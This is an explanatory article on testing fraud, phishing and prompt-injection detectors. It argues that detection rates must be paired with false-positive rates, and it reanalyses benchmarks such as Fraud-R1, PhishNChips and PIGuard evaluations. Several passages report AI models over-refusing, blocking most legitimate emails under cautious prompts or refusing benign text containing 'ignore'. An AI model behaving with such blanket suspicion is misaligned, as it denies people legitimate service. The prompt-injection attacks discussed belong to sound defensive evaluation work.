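# How to test classifiers that flag adversarial counterparties without rewarding suspicion of everyone

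## Why a detection rate alone rewards flagging everyone

Software agents built on language models now buy services, negotiate prices and read mail for the people and firms that run them. Some spend money without anyone approving each payment. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026), a fraud benchmark from the company Gordon AI, describes such agents working on payment systems where nobody can reverse a settled payment. An agent's *counterparty* is the person, company or other AI agent on the other side of a payment, message or negotiation. A *legitimate* counterparty acts in good faith, and an *adversarial* one acts to deceive or exploit. A *detector* is whatever is used to tell them apart, whether a separate classifier, the agent's own model or a human reviewer, and a *flag* is its verdict that a counterparty is adversarial.

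A detection rate is the share of known frauds that a detector flags. The easiest way to raise it is to flag everyone, and adding more frauds to the test doesn't change that.

### One hundred sellers

Suppose a purchasing agent meets 100 sellers in a test, 50 fraudulent and 50 honest. The agent reads each seller's listing and messages and flags 60 sellers, 45 fraudulent and 15 honest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
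|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 45 (true positives) | 5 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Legitimate | 15 (false positives) | 35 (true negatives) | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The top row gives the *true-positive rate* (TPR), also called recall, sensitivity or detection rate. It is the share of adversarial counterparties that the detector flags, which is 45/50, or 0.90. The row below gives the *false-positive rate* (FPR), the share of legitimate counterparties that the detector flags, which is 15/50, or 0.30. Specificity is one minus the FPR, here 0.70. The "Flagged" column gives *precision*, the share of flagged sellers who are fraudulent, which is 45/60, or 0.75.

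Unlike TPR and FPR, precision depends on the mix of sellers. The *base rate* is the share of counterparties met in use that are adversarial. A test author who picks fifty of each sets it at 50%, which few real markets have. Suppose one seller in a hundred is a fraud. Among 10,000 sellers, the same agent would then flag 90 of the 100 frauds and 2,970 of the 9,900 honest sellers, for a precision of about 3%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a much better defence, which stops 90% of attacks and disturbs only 1% of legitimate interactions. At a 1% base rate, it still makes 990 needless interventions for every 900 attacks it stops.

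The difference *J* = TPR − FPR, here 0.60, is a single number that does not depend on the base rate. W. J. Youden proposed it for medical tests in 1950, though C. S. Peirce had published the formula in *Science* in 1884, in *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*. *J* is 1 for a perfect detector, 0 for one that flags the same share of both groups, and negative for one that flags honest sellers more often than fraudulent ones. *Balanced accuracy*, the mean of TPR and specificity, is the same measure on a different scale. It equals (1 + *J*)/2, so the purchasing agent scores 0.80 and a useless detector scores 0.50.

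Many detectors score how suspicious something is and flag any score above a *threshold*. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so neither TPR nor FPR can fall. The trade-off is severe in Srivastava and Paul's simulated traffic, where honest prices drift and 14.6% of honest purchases cost more than 1.15 times the quoted price. Overcharging sellers ask between 1.15 and 1.70 times the quote, so a price check with its threshold at 1.15 would catch practically all of the overcharging but would also flag that 14.6% of honest purchases. Calibration on clean traffic set the threshold at 1.45 instead, which only 4.8% of honest purchases exceed, and the whole set of detectors then caught 3% of the overcharging sessions.

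A detector built on a language model may have no numeric threshold. An instruction in the prompt to err on the side of caution serves the same purpose.

### A detector that ignores the evidence

A different purchasing agent reads nothing and flags each seller at random with probability *p*.

A classifier that flags each seller at random with probability *p* flags, on average, 50*p* of the 50 fraudulent sellers, so its TPR is *p*. It also flags an average of 50*p* of the 50 honest sellers, because the draw doesn't depend on whether the seller is honest, so its FPR is *p* too. Its J, which is TPR − FPR, is therefore *p* − *p* = 0. The operator can still get any TPR from 0 to 1 by choosing *p*.

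| Detector | TPR | FPR | J | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the listings | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Ignores them, *p* = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Ignores them, *p* = 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Ignores them, *p* = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

If TPR is the only measure, the blind detector ties with the agent that reads the listings when *p* = 0.9 and beats it when *p* = 1.

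The random draw is only there to keep the algebra short. A detector that flagged every seller whose name begins with a letter from A to M would do no better, as long as frauds and honest sellers choose their names alike. What matters is that the flag is statistically independent of the true label. (With 50 cases on each side, the measured J will wander a little from zero by luck.)

A more realistic worry than a coin-toss detector is one that has some skill but also applies blanket distrust, and the same arithmetic covers it. Suppose the purchasing agent's operator instructs it to flag a random half of the sellers it would otherwise have cleared. On average, this flags half of the five missed frauds, raising TPR from 0.90 to 0.95, and half of the 35 cleared honest sellers, raising FPR from 0.30 to 0.65. J falls from 0.60 to 0.30.

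In general, if the detector flags a share *q* of those it would have cleared, then

- new TPR = TPR + *q*(1 − TPR)
- new FPR = FPR + *q*(1 − FPR)
- new J = (1 − *q*) × J

So if a detector has some skill but misses some frauds, adding blind suspicion raises its detection rate and lowers J, until at *q* = 1 it flags everyone. Someone who repeatedly rewrites the prompt and keeps whichever version catches the most frauds will drift toward flagging everyone without meaning to. The result is *universal suspicion*, which means flagging counterparties at a high rate whether or not they are adversarial.

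Extra flags aren't always random, though. If the suspicion scores help distinguish frauds from honest sellers, lowering the threshold can catch many more frauds while flagging few more honest sellers, which raises J. A rise in TPR from 0.90 to 0.95 could come from either random or informed flagging, and the only way to tell is to check how many more honest sellers were flagged.

Garak, an open-source security scanner from Nvidia, includes a detector close to the *p* = 1 detector. It looks for the *absence* of a refusal and gives the top score to every ordinary sentence. Srivastava and Paul included garak in a comparison of detectors for frauds that show up in an agent's written reasoning, such as a plan to split a payment to stay under a limit, but they left this detector out. It would presumably have had the highest recall.

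Looking only at the FPR fails in the mirror-image way. A detector that flags nobody never wrongs an honest seller, and its FPR is a perfect zero. In the same comparison a keyword list and the rest of the garak panel both had an FPR of zero, and both caught none of the frauds. (Garak was working as designed: it scored 1.0 on a jailbreak that Srivastava and Paul supplied as a control. Evading a payment limit is just not a jailbreak.)

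Of the two remaining detectors, a language model with a rubric caught 26% of the frauds on average at an FPR of 13.3%, while a set of hand-written patterns caught 20% at an FPR of zero. The language model has higher recall, but the patterns have a higher J, 0.20 to 0.13. Srivastava and Paul don't rank either detector above the other without a model of how much harm each kind of error does. That seems right, since weighting TPR and FPR equally, as J does, is itself an assumption about those harms. They also point out that recall figures are comparable only at equal FPR.

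### Grove's paired indicators

Managers ran into this problem long before anyone benchmarked a language model. In *High output management*, the Intel executive Grove (1983) writes that indicators direct attention, much as a cyclist tends to steer towards whatever he is looking at, in a passage reproduced by Leadership Library. A firm that starts to measure its inventory carefully will probably cut it. That is good up to a point, but past that point the firm cannot meet a change in demand without running short. Grove advises pairing indicators to measure "both effect and counter-effect". In the excerpts in *'High Output Management' by Andrew S. Grove* (2016), his example is to track shortages alongside inventory levels, because a rise in shortages will push managers to stop cutting. He adds that when an indicator counts output, its partner should stress the quality of the work.

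For a detector, caught frauds are the output, and wrongly flagged honest parties correspond to the shortages. A *counter-metric* is a second measure, reported with the first, that gets worse when someone raises the first by the wrong means. Many second measures don't meet this definition. Running cost and response time, for example, hardly change when a detector flags everyone. Precision can also fail if the test contains few honest parties. With 95 frauds and 5 honest sellers, a detector that flags everyone has a precision of 95%.

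The FPR does qualify if the tester measures it on legitimate parties and counts everything that a wrongly suspected party suffers. *FraudBench* (2026), a test of banking agents, reports the share of legitimate requests that the agent completes without an unnecessary refusal or escalation. If escalations didn't count, an agent could keep its FPR at zero by sending every honest customer to a human reviewer.

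The FPR also has to come from the same run as the TPR, with the same model and prompt. Suppose a neutral prompt gives a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.05, while a prompt that urges vigilance gives 0.98 and 0.40. J, the TPR minus the FPR, is then 0.75 for the neutral prompt and 0.58 for the vigilant one. A report that combined the vigilant prompt's TPR with the FPR from an older test of the neutral prompt would give a J of 0.93, which neither prompt achieved.

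The threshold needs the same care, particularly when several detectors feed one decision. Srivastava and Paul found that seven detectors, each set to flag 10% of clean traffic, together sent 47% of it to review. An honest counterparty is held up if any one of the seven flags it, so the false positive rate that matters is the one for the combined decision. They therefore calibrated the combined score, using only clean traffic, and not recall on the attacks, to choose thresholds.

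### Fraud-R1, a benchmark with no honest messages

*Fraud-R1* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models, current in early 2025, on 8,564 messages, emails and job adverts in English and Chinese. The team discarded ambiguous fraud cases, leaving 146 real ones, and extracted the strategies and aims behind them. DeepSeek-R1 used these to write new texts, which the team filtered down to 2,141. The model then rewrote each text three times, adding credibility, then urgency, then an emotional appeal.

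Each model under test received these texts in two roles, as an assistant advising a user who had received the message and as the recipient. A *judge model* (a language model that labels each reply for scoring, here GPT-4o-mini) decided whether the reply had identified the fraud, fallen for it, or asked for more details. If the reply asked for details, the model received the next, more persuasive version of the text, and four rounds without identifying the fraud counted as a failure. The headline figure, the defence success rate, is the number of successes divided by the 2,141 base texts.

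All 8,564 texts in Fraud-R1 are fraudulent, so the defence success rate is a TPR, and there are no legitimate messages from which to fill in the "Legitimate" row of the table of sellers. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026), which introduces the phishing experiment PhishNChips, notes the same omission and calls it a common gap across fraud benchmarks.

The judge model's instructions widen the gap. They tell it to count a reply as a success immediately if it uses a defining word such as "fraud", "suspicious" or "risk", and also to count replies that mix trust with a warning. One of the example answers only advises vigilance because the text could be a scam. A program that answered every message with "this could be a scam" should score close to 100%. The labels are also noisy. On 100 sampled replies, human labellers agreed with the judge model 76% of the time in English and 70%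 in Chinese.

One of the failures that Yang and colleagues print shows why a test needs honest messages too. The text offers cheaper instalments from the credit service of JD, a Chinese retailer, and tells the customer to log in to their own JD account and confirm by text message. GPT-4o, playing the customer, planned to check the offer through the official app or website. After a more persuasive version of the message, it planned to look the offer up in the app and activate it if it was suitable, and the judge model recorded a failure. A genuine lender could send almost the same notice, and roughly this reply would then be sensible. Because Fraud-R1 has no honest messages, it cannot show whether a model that flags the text has spotted something wrong with it or simply flags every notice about credit.

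The score is still useful, mostly when it is low, because an FPR cannot be less than zero and so J cannot exceed the TPR. GLM-3-turbo, with the lowest overall score at 38.92%, has a J of at most 0.39 on these texts, leaving aside errors by the judge model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the highest at 92.55%, could have a J anywhere from −0.07 to 0.93. The clearest case is the fake job adverts in the role-play setting, where eleven of the 15 models scored below 2%. Those models missed more than 98% of the fake adverts, so they would be poor detectors even if they never flagged an honest one.

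Changes in the detection rate are harder to interpret. GPT-4o identified 76.67% of the fake job adverts as an assistant and 1.33% in role-play. Yang and colleagues conclude from drops like this one that role-play damages a model's ability to detect fraud. The drop could also occur because role-play makes the model readier to accept any job advert, including honest ones. If GPT-4o as an assistant also warns against 70% of honest adverts, its J was only about 0.07, and role-play removed a lot of suspicion but very little skill. If it warns against 5% of them, the loss of skill is large. Running both prompts over a few hundred honest job adverts would show which explanation is right.

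## Cases in which detection rose because suspicion of everyone rose

PhishNChips, the phishing experiment in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, includes the honest messages that Fraud-R1 lacks. Its author, Ron Litvak, had 11 language models read 1,000 phishing emails and 1,000 legitimate ones, all synthetic, under ten system prompts, which are the standing instructions an operator gives a model before it sees any messages. For each email, the model answered 1 to follow the link or 0 to block it, for a total of 220,000 decisions.

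The phishing emails contain real malicious links from the public feeds PhishTank and OpenPhish, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the text around them. The legitimate emails include receipts, shipping updates, calendar invitations and shared files. Litvak chose fast, cheap models that a company might have used to sort mail in early 2026. Newer models have come out since, so the scores of particular models are already dated.

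### Asking the models to be careful

Six of the ten prompts set a tone without explaining what phishing looks like. The security-first prompt, for instance, describes a security-focused assistant that should "err on the side of caution". These are the averages over all 11 models:

| Prompt | Gist | TPR | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security-first | Protect the user, be cautious | 93% | 57% | 0.36 |
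| Balanced | Sort safe links from phishing, efficiently | 70% | 30% | 0.40 |
| Trust-context | Colleagues share documents all the time | 63% | 32% | 0.31 |
| Helpful | Don't be overly restrictive | 60% | 36% | 0.25 |
| Baseline | The bare task | 57% | 23% | 0.34 |
| Efficiency-first | The boss is busy, don't over-verify | 45% | 26% | 0.19 |

(J comes from the unrounded rates.)

Compared with the bare task, the security-first prompt cut missed phishing from 43% to 7%, but it also raised the share of legitimate mail blocked from 23% to 57%. J barely changed, going from 0.34 to 0.36. The balanced prompt has a higher J than the security-first prompt, although its TPR is 23 points lower. A test that counted only caught phishing would still rank the security-first prompt first by a wide margin.

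The extra blocking was still more accurate than random flagging. To get from a TPR of 57% to 93% by flagging at random, the models would have had to block about 84% of everything they had let through, and the FPR would have risen to about 87%. The cautious wording worked more like a lower threshold. The models caught a lot more phishing, but the share of honest mail they blocked rose by almost exactly the same number of percentage points.

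The 57% looks even worse given how innocuous the legitimate emails are. Litvak's rules excluded urgent language, requests to verify anything and requests for passwords from these emails. Nearly all have a personal greeting and mention earlier contact. Real inboxes also contain password resets and overdue invoices, and a model this cautious would probably block more of those.

Asking models to be less suspicious didn't reliably make them so. Under the helpful prompt, which asks them not to block legitimate requests, they blocked 36% of legitimate mail, more than they did without that instruction. The efficiency-first prompt did worse than the bare task on both detection and false positives.

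Litvak reports the FPR elsewhere in his study, but gives only recall for a side experiment on two Gemini models. In that experiment, he varied the system prompt and the wording of the question separately. With a neutral question, a security-minded system prompt raised Gemini 3 Flash's recall from 52.8% to 98.5%, and he concludes that the system prompt matters more than the question. Without the FPR, these results show that the system prompt changed how often the model blocked phishing, but not whether the model got any better at telling phishing from honest mail.

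### Recall and J rank the models differently

Averaging over the same six prompts for each model gives this table, in order of recall:

| Model | TPR | FPR | J | Rank by J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.9% | 70.2% | 0.268 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.7% | 51.7% | 0.430 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 0.133 | 11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.2% | 25.0% | 0.471 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.5% | 11.1% | 0.504 | 1 |
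| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.5% | 9.8% | 0.477 | 2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 56.6% | 32.8% | 0.238 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.5% | 32.1% | 0.224 | 8 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 46.4% | 19.2% | 0.271 | 5 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 43.5% | 24.6% | 0.188 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 15.1% | 0.176 | 10 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the highest recall and comes sixth by J. Claude Haiku 4.5 goes from third to last, below GPT-4o-mini, which missed two thirds of the phishing. Gemini 3 Flash comes first by J although it let through nearly four phishing emails in ten. That is a poor record for a mail filter, and it shows what J leaves out: someone who fears a stolen password much more than a lost receipt might still prefer GPT-5.2. (Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the phishing texts, so its first place deserves some caution. The two Gemini models lead on Litvak's own composite score, Safetility, too.)

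The J column measures the decisions each model made under six vague prompts, not what each model is capable of. A more specific prompt produced very different results.

### A better prompt, until the honest mail changed

Litvak also wrote prompts that direct the model to check whether the link in an email goes to the same domain as the sender's address. GPT-4o-mini had blocked over 99% of the phishing under the security-first prompt, with an FPR of about 83%. With the simplest domain-check prompt, it blocked 93.7%, with an FPR of 3.8%. Its J rose from roughly 0.17 to 0.90 even though its recall fell.

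The domain check reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's false positives far more than its recall. Recall was 75.4%, some 19 points below its average for the six vague prompts, but its FPR fell from 81.2% to 2.6%, so its J rose from 0.13 to 0.73. Litvak presents Haiku as a capable model made worse by narrow instructions, which is true of its recall but not of its J.

However, these FPRs depend heavily on which legitimate emails were in the test. In 98.4% of them, the link and the sender share a domain, so a model that treats matching domains as a sign of legitimacy will rarely block one. Plenty of legitimate emails link to a different domain, such as when a colleague shares a Google document from a work address or a calendar invitation links to Zoom. Litvak therefore wrote another 100 legitimate emails of this kind and reports results for two models under the domain check. GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% of them,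 compared with 3.8% of the legitimate emails in the main set, and Grok 4.1 Fast blocked 89%, compared with 1.1%.

The main set already held a hint of this. Sixteen of its legitimate emails had mismatched domains, and the models blocked them 54% of the time, against 7.4% for the others. Sixteen emails out of a thousand barely affect an average. If one honest email in five linked to another domain, GPT-4o-mini's FPR would be about 17% by these figures, more than four times what the main set shows. So a prompt can add real skill on one mix of mail and still amount to near-universal suspicion of a whole class of honest senders. (Attackers can also adapt to whatever cue a prompt relies on, and Litvak found that most models' recall then fell sharply.)

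The same wording can affect models very differently. One variant of the domain check adds an instruction to lean toward blocking because a missed phishing email is worse than a false positive. With this variant, Grok 4.1 Fast caught 96.7% of the phishing at a false positive rate (FPR) of 5.0%, while DeepSeek v3.2 caught 99.8% at an FPR of 89.7%. DeepSeek had higher recall, but its J (recall minus FPR) was only 0.10, compared with 0.92 for Grok.

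Litvak attributes such gaps to a model's "pre-deployment disposition", the habits it learned in training and applies to any prompt. This is more a label for the pattern than an explanation, because he sorted the models into types using the same results. It is still a useful warning to anyone who tests a prompt on one model and deploys it on another.

### Games that teach people to distrust news

People, too, can become more suspicious without becoming more discerning. The best-studied example is *Bad News*, a free browser game that over a million people have played. Players spend about 15 minutes as producers of fake news, winning followers with six common tricks such as impersonation and conspiracy theories. The game is meant to help them recognise those tricks later. *Go Viral!* is a similar five-minute game about COVID-19.

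*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed the data from five papers on these games. Participants rated true and fake news items on a seven-point scale before and after playing, and most of the papers included a control group that played Tetris or did nothing. The five papers compared average ratings, and most concluded that the games help people spot misinformation. Two of them left the true items out of their main analysis, the same problem as in Fraud-R1.

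Treat a fake item as an adversarial case and a low reliability rating as a flag. For each participant, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham calculated the *AUC*, which is the probability that a randomly chosen fake item looks more suspicious to that person than a randomly chosen true one, with ties counting half. Someone who can't tell true from fake scores 0.5 on average, and someone who never mixes them up scores 1. They measured the general tendency to call news false separately, with an index called B″D. Written in terms of flags, it is

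B″D = [TPR × FPR − (1 − TPR)(1 − FPR)] / [TPR × FPR + (1 − TPR)(1 − FPR)]

They calculated B″D at each step of the rating scale and averaged the results. B″D is −1 for a person who flags nothing and +1 for a person who flags everything. The purchasing agent with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 has a B″D of 0.59. If it also flags a random half of the sellers it had cleared, its B″D rises to 0.94.

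A 2020 trial by Basol and colleagues is a clear example. Among the 96 people who played Bad News, the average AUC went from 0.73 to 0.75, a difference that chance could easily produce, while B″D went from 0.07 to 0.24. Among the 102 who played Tetris, neither number changed much. Pooling eight groups that played one of the games and five control groups gave these changes, in standard deviations:

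| | Game groups | Control groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (AUC) | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 (p = .606) |
| General suspicion (B″D) | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.41 (p = .012) |

The games made people call more news false, both real and fake, and there's no good evidence here that they made anyone better at telling which news was false. The paper's title claims slightly more than that, since a difference of 0.08 with that p-value has a 95% confidence interval of very roughly −0.2 to 0.4, which leaves room for a modest gain in skill.

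The apparent exception was the largest of the five papers, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2019), in which AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.91 among 13,564 players who rated items inside the game. The only two true items were that Donald Trump wanted a wall on the Mexican border and that Britain would leave the European Union in 2019. Players rated these 6.1 out of 7 on average before the game started. The fake items, such as a delay to *Game of Thrones* over a salary dispute, were ones anybody might doubt. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that no game was likely to shake belief in such famous headlines, so any general increase in suspicion would show up only on the fake items. The matching domains in PhishNChips hid suspicion in much the same way.

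They also object to comparing simple differences between rates. In several of the studies, belief in fake news fell further than belief in true news. A person who merely becomes more suspicious can produce the same pattern if the trade-off between the two rates is a curve, as it was in these data, so the pattern alone doesn't establish better judgement. The same objection applies to J, which is also a difference between two rates and can change when only the threshold has moved.

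When witnesses see the people in a police lineup one at a time, they make fewer correct and fewer mistaken identifications than when they see everyone together. Researchers long considered this the better procedure because it gave a higher ratio of correct to mistaken identifications. As Modirrousta-Galian and Higham recount, a 2012 analysis by Mickes and colleagues separated witnesses' caution from their accuracy and reached the opposite conclusion.

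### The replications and the reply

Iyengar and colleagues tested the Bad News game on 1,002 people in India in 2023 and found that discrimination improved by 0.45 standard deviations. However, everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and a different set afterwards, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for about half of them. Discrimination did not improve (a change of 0.04 standard deviations).

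General suspicion didn't rise significantly either (d = 0.10), so this result is a problem for both sides. Suspicion rose only among participants who saw the headlines in the original order, and the evidence for that is weak. The study had no control group. Each test also had only two true headlines, so at any given cut-off on the rating scale, a participant's false positive rate could only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Seabrooke and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses, which came from the design they were checking.

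Two other later experiments, both listed by Seabrooke and colleagues, fit the 2023 reanalysis better. Graham and colleagues tested 353 Canadian undergraduates, and Roozenbeek and colleagues tested 1,216 people online. In both experiments, players became more suspicious but no more discerning.

The main reply to the critics comes from Leder and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that the game does improve discrimination when players also do exercises with feedback on their answers. The fourth experiment in their series is the most informative, because all 2,558 participants played Bad News and only some of them did the exercises. The changes were as follows, in standard deviations:

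| | Discrimination | General suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Game with feedback exercises | +0.06 | +0.16 |
| Game alone | −0.05 | +0.35 |

The game alone made players more suspicious of news in general, as critics had said. When feedback was added, discrimination improved slightly and suspicion rose less than half as much. The fifth and sixth experiments had no comparison group. Discrimination rose by 0.06 in the fifth, which was not statistically significant, and by 0.19 in the sixth. Players in the sixth also became slightly less inclined to call news false, so a general increase in suspicion can't explain their improvement.

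Seabrooke and colleagues call these gains negligible, along with one that Axelsson and colleagues found among 516 Swedish school students. The gains are small, but by the same standard so is the 0.16 rise in suspicion in the feedback group. The effect size that Seabrooke and colleagues give for the Swedish study, d = 0.06, also looks odd, because the average AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.91, and a smaller rise in the 2019 data came out as 0.17. Axelsson and colleagues may have calculated their effect size differently, in which case the gain may be larger than it looks. But their study had no control group, so it's hard to attribute the gain to the game.

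In contrast, a 2023 meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues found that this kind of training does improve discernment. It covered a wider range of formats than the two games, apparently including videos and texts, and Seabrooke and colleagues suggest that this explains the disagreement. The dispute isn't settled, but both sides now report discrimination and suspicion as separate numbers, which the early papers did not.

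### A model trained to find fraud

Lu, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, tested four language models on real scams. They gathered 175,430 scam messages and conversations from screenshots posted on Reddit between June 2020 and December 2025. The honest examples came from Topical-Chat, a public collection of ordinary human conversations. They asked all four models, in the same short question, whether the text looked like a scam.

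The summary of the results mentions false-positive rates as high as 60.2% and miss rates as high as 18.8%, but these figures come from two different models. GPT-5 had the 18.8% miss rate, and the 60.2% false-positive rate came from Mistral Fraud, a model that its makers had trained on synthetic fraud transcripts specifically to detect fraud. Since no model missed more scams than GPT-5, Mistral Fraud's J must lie between 0.21 and 0.40. LLaMA 3.3, which had no such training, missed 6.9% of the scams at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, for a J of 0.93.

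Of the four language models that Lu, Butler and colleagues tested, only one fits their conclusion that language models are "overly sensitive" to harmless messages. The other three had fairly low false positive rates, and their main fault was letting scams through.

The test's honest messages come from Topical-Chat, a set of casual conversations. It probably contains few messages from banks, couriers or recruiters, which are the honest messages that a scam detector is most likely to flag wrongly. A model with an FPR of 0.5% on small talk may therefore have a much higher one on delivery notices. Mistral Fraud's 60.2% is even worse given that small talk should be easy to clear. The messages labeled as scams come from Reddit forums where people post partly to ask whether something is a scam, so a few may be genuine messages that a model was right to clear.

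The models had the most trouble with wrong-number scams. These open with a friendly message that seems to be meant for somebody else, and the request for money comes much later. The first message may be identical to one sent by honest mistake. A detector could catch all of these scams by flagging anybody who texts the wrong number, and a test would only reveal this if its honest examples included real wrong-number texts.

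### What a before-and-after comparison adds

A prompt, a training game and a model's own disposition can each raise the flag rate without adding skill, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Litvak ran the same models on the same emails under different prompts, so the change in wording is the obvious cause of the extra blocking. The game studies compared the same people before and after playing, and most also had a control group. Lu, Butler and colleagues tested Mistral Fraud but not the ordinary Mistral model it was built from, which might have flagged just as many harmless conversations without any fraud training.

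The causes also differ in how easily someone can undo them. In one trial, the extra suspicion from Bad News faded by itself, and Modirrousta-Galian and Higham could no longer detect it nine weeks later. An operator can rewrite a prompt in a few minutes. A model's disposition lasts until the model is retrained or replaced, but a good prompt can offset much of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 blocked 70.2% of the legitimate emails on average under the six vague prompts and 4.6% with the domain check. A high FPR is therefore a reason to try another prompt before giving up on the model, as long as the new prompt is then tested on honest cases that weren't used to write it.

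## Choosing the legitimate and adversarial test cases

A detector's false-positive rate can vary widely depending on which legitimate cases it is tested on. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen detectors for *prompt injection*, an attack in which someone plants instructions in an email, web page or product listing for an AI agent to read and obey. One of them, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of business emails. But when tested on harmless text returned by an agent's own tools, it flagged 30.1% in one set of tasks and 66.9% in another.

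To ensure the tool text was harmless, Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task in the agent benchmarks AgentDojo and τ-bench, with no attacker present. The tools returned mostly routine records and confirmations. PIGuard, another of the detectors, gave a suspicion score of 1.00 to a bank tool's message that a password had been updated.

| Detector | FPR, general text | FPR, AgentDojo | FPR, τ-bench |
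|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 66.9% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 18.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

(General text here means software documentation, business emails and educational web pages.)

Anyone choosing between ProtectAI v2 and Qualifire Sentinel based on their results on the general text would pick the wrong one for screening tool outputs. The detectors' rankings by false positive rate were much more similar between the two agent benchmarks, with a Kendall correlation of 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. So a false positive rate can carry over to similar material, but a tester has to show the material is similar.

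### Spectrum bias

Medicine calls this problem *spectrum bias*, a term that dates from shortly after 1978, when Ransohoff and Feinstein pointed out that a study with too narrow a range of sick or healthy people can misrepresent how a test performs in practice. Almost any test looks good if a study compares patients in the last stages of a disease with healthy young volunteers, because the study leaves out mild cases and people with similar symptoms from another cause. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* argues for the term "spectrum effect", because tests really do perform differently in different groups.

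This qualifies the earlier point that J does not depend on the base rate. Doubling the number of frauds leaves the expected TPR unchanged only if the new frauds are like the old ones. In a real market, a rise in fraud may bring in cruder or cleverer frauds.

The adversarial cases can also be too easy. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* examines research on police officers who judge whether someone has taken drugs. In one laboratory study, officers were worse at spotting people on lower doses, but the highlighted accuracy figures came from doses three and six times the usual prescription. Another study included only drivers whom other officers had already arrested and who still looked impaired in a quick check. A fraud benchmark built from victims' reports may have a similar flaw, because victims can report only the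 frauds they notice.

### Choosing the legitimate parties

The legitimate test cases should start with a random sample of the legitimate counterparties that the agent meets in use, including routine ones. This sample gives the FPR that an operator should expect day to day. Restricting it to established customers with clean records, just because their labels are easy to confirm, would leave out new accounts and other legitimate counterparties that are harder to recognize.

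The test set also needs hard cases, which are legitimate parties who share surface signs with bad actors. A caterer may need an answer within the hour because the fish will spoil. A shop may have opened last week, or a foreign supplier may accept only bank transfers. A buyer may offer half the asking price and refuse to go higher, yet still pay on time. Counting how often each sign appears in the adversarial cases and in the ordinary legitimate ones shows which signs matter, and the hard cases should use those with the largest gaps.

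False positive rates for ordinary and hard-to-classify legitimate sellers should be reported separately, because the test's author can set the combined rate by choosing the mix. If a detector flags 2% of ordinary sellers and 40% of hard ones, its combined rate is 5.8% when one seller in ten is hard and 21% when half are.

*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) shows that a combined refusal rate can hide large differences between subjects. It reports tests of StruQ and SecAlign, two methods of training a language model to resist prompt injection, on 61 harmless samples containing words such as "ignore" and "override". StruQ models refused about 70% of the samples whatever the subject, including a note on how to ignore whitespace when comparing two versions of a file. SecAlign models refused 3.3–6.7% of the general samples but 45–65% of those about security, so SecAlign might be tolerable for a company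 that sells garden furniture but nearly unusable for a security consultancy.

Where possible, a test set should pair each hard legitimate case with an adversarial case that differs only in what makes it adversarial. For example, two new sellers ask for a bank transfer by tonight, one to an account in its registered company's name and the other to an account in a stranger's name. A detector that flags both has reacted to the deadline, the new seller or the transfer, and not to the name on the account.

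### A held-out set from another source

The test set needs some held-out cases from an entirely different source, because randomly splitting one collection leaves the habits of whoever wrote it in both halves.

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained three prompt-injection detectors and tested them on several kinds of harmless prompt. One detector had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) above 0.98 on a held-out part of its own data, but it flagged about a third of the harmless security-related prompts drawn from public collections.

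They then tried adding hard harmless examples to the training data. False positives almost disappeared on the hard prompts they had curated themselves but remained common on the public ones, and adding more examples of the same kind didn't help. Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem either. With F1 kept at 0.95 or above, the lowest false positive rate on the public prompts averaged 22.6% for the best of the three designs.

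Had Shire and Kim tested only on their own hard prompts, the remedy would have looked like a complete success. (They chose all these prompts to be difficult, and they warn against reading the rates as estimates for live traffic. They also didn't try training on examples that resembled the public prompts, which might well work.)

The held-out set should also be new to the detector, so testers often need to check the detector's training data. At a false positive rate of 1%, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code with planted instructions, but only 2.1% of the attacks in AgentDojo. Liu found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's published training data.

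Overlap in the attacks alone seems to matter less. PIGuard had also been trained on 53 of the 62 attack instructions in another collection, InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed all 62 inside tool outputs, PIGuard detected the 53 from its training data no more often than the nine new ones (52.1% against 55.8%).

### NotInject, a set of harmless prompts with suspicious words

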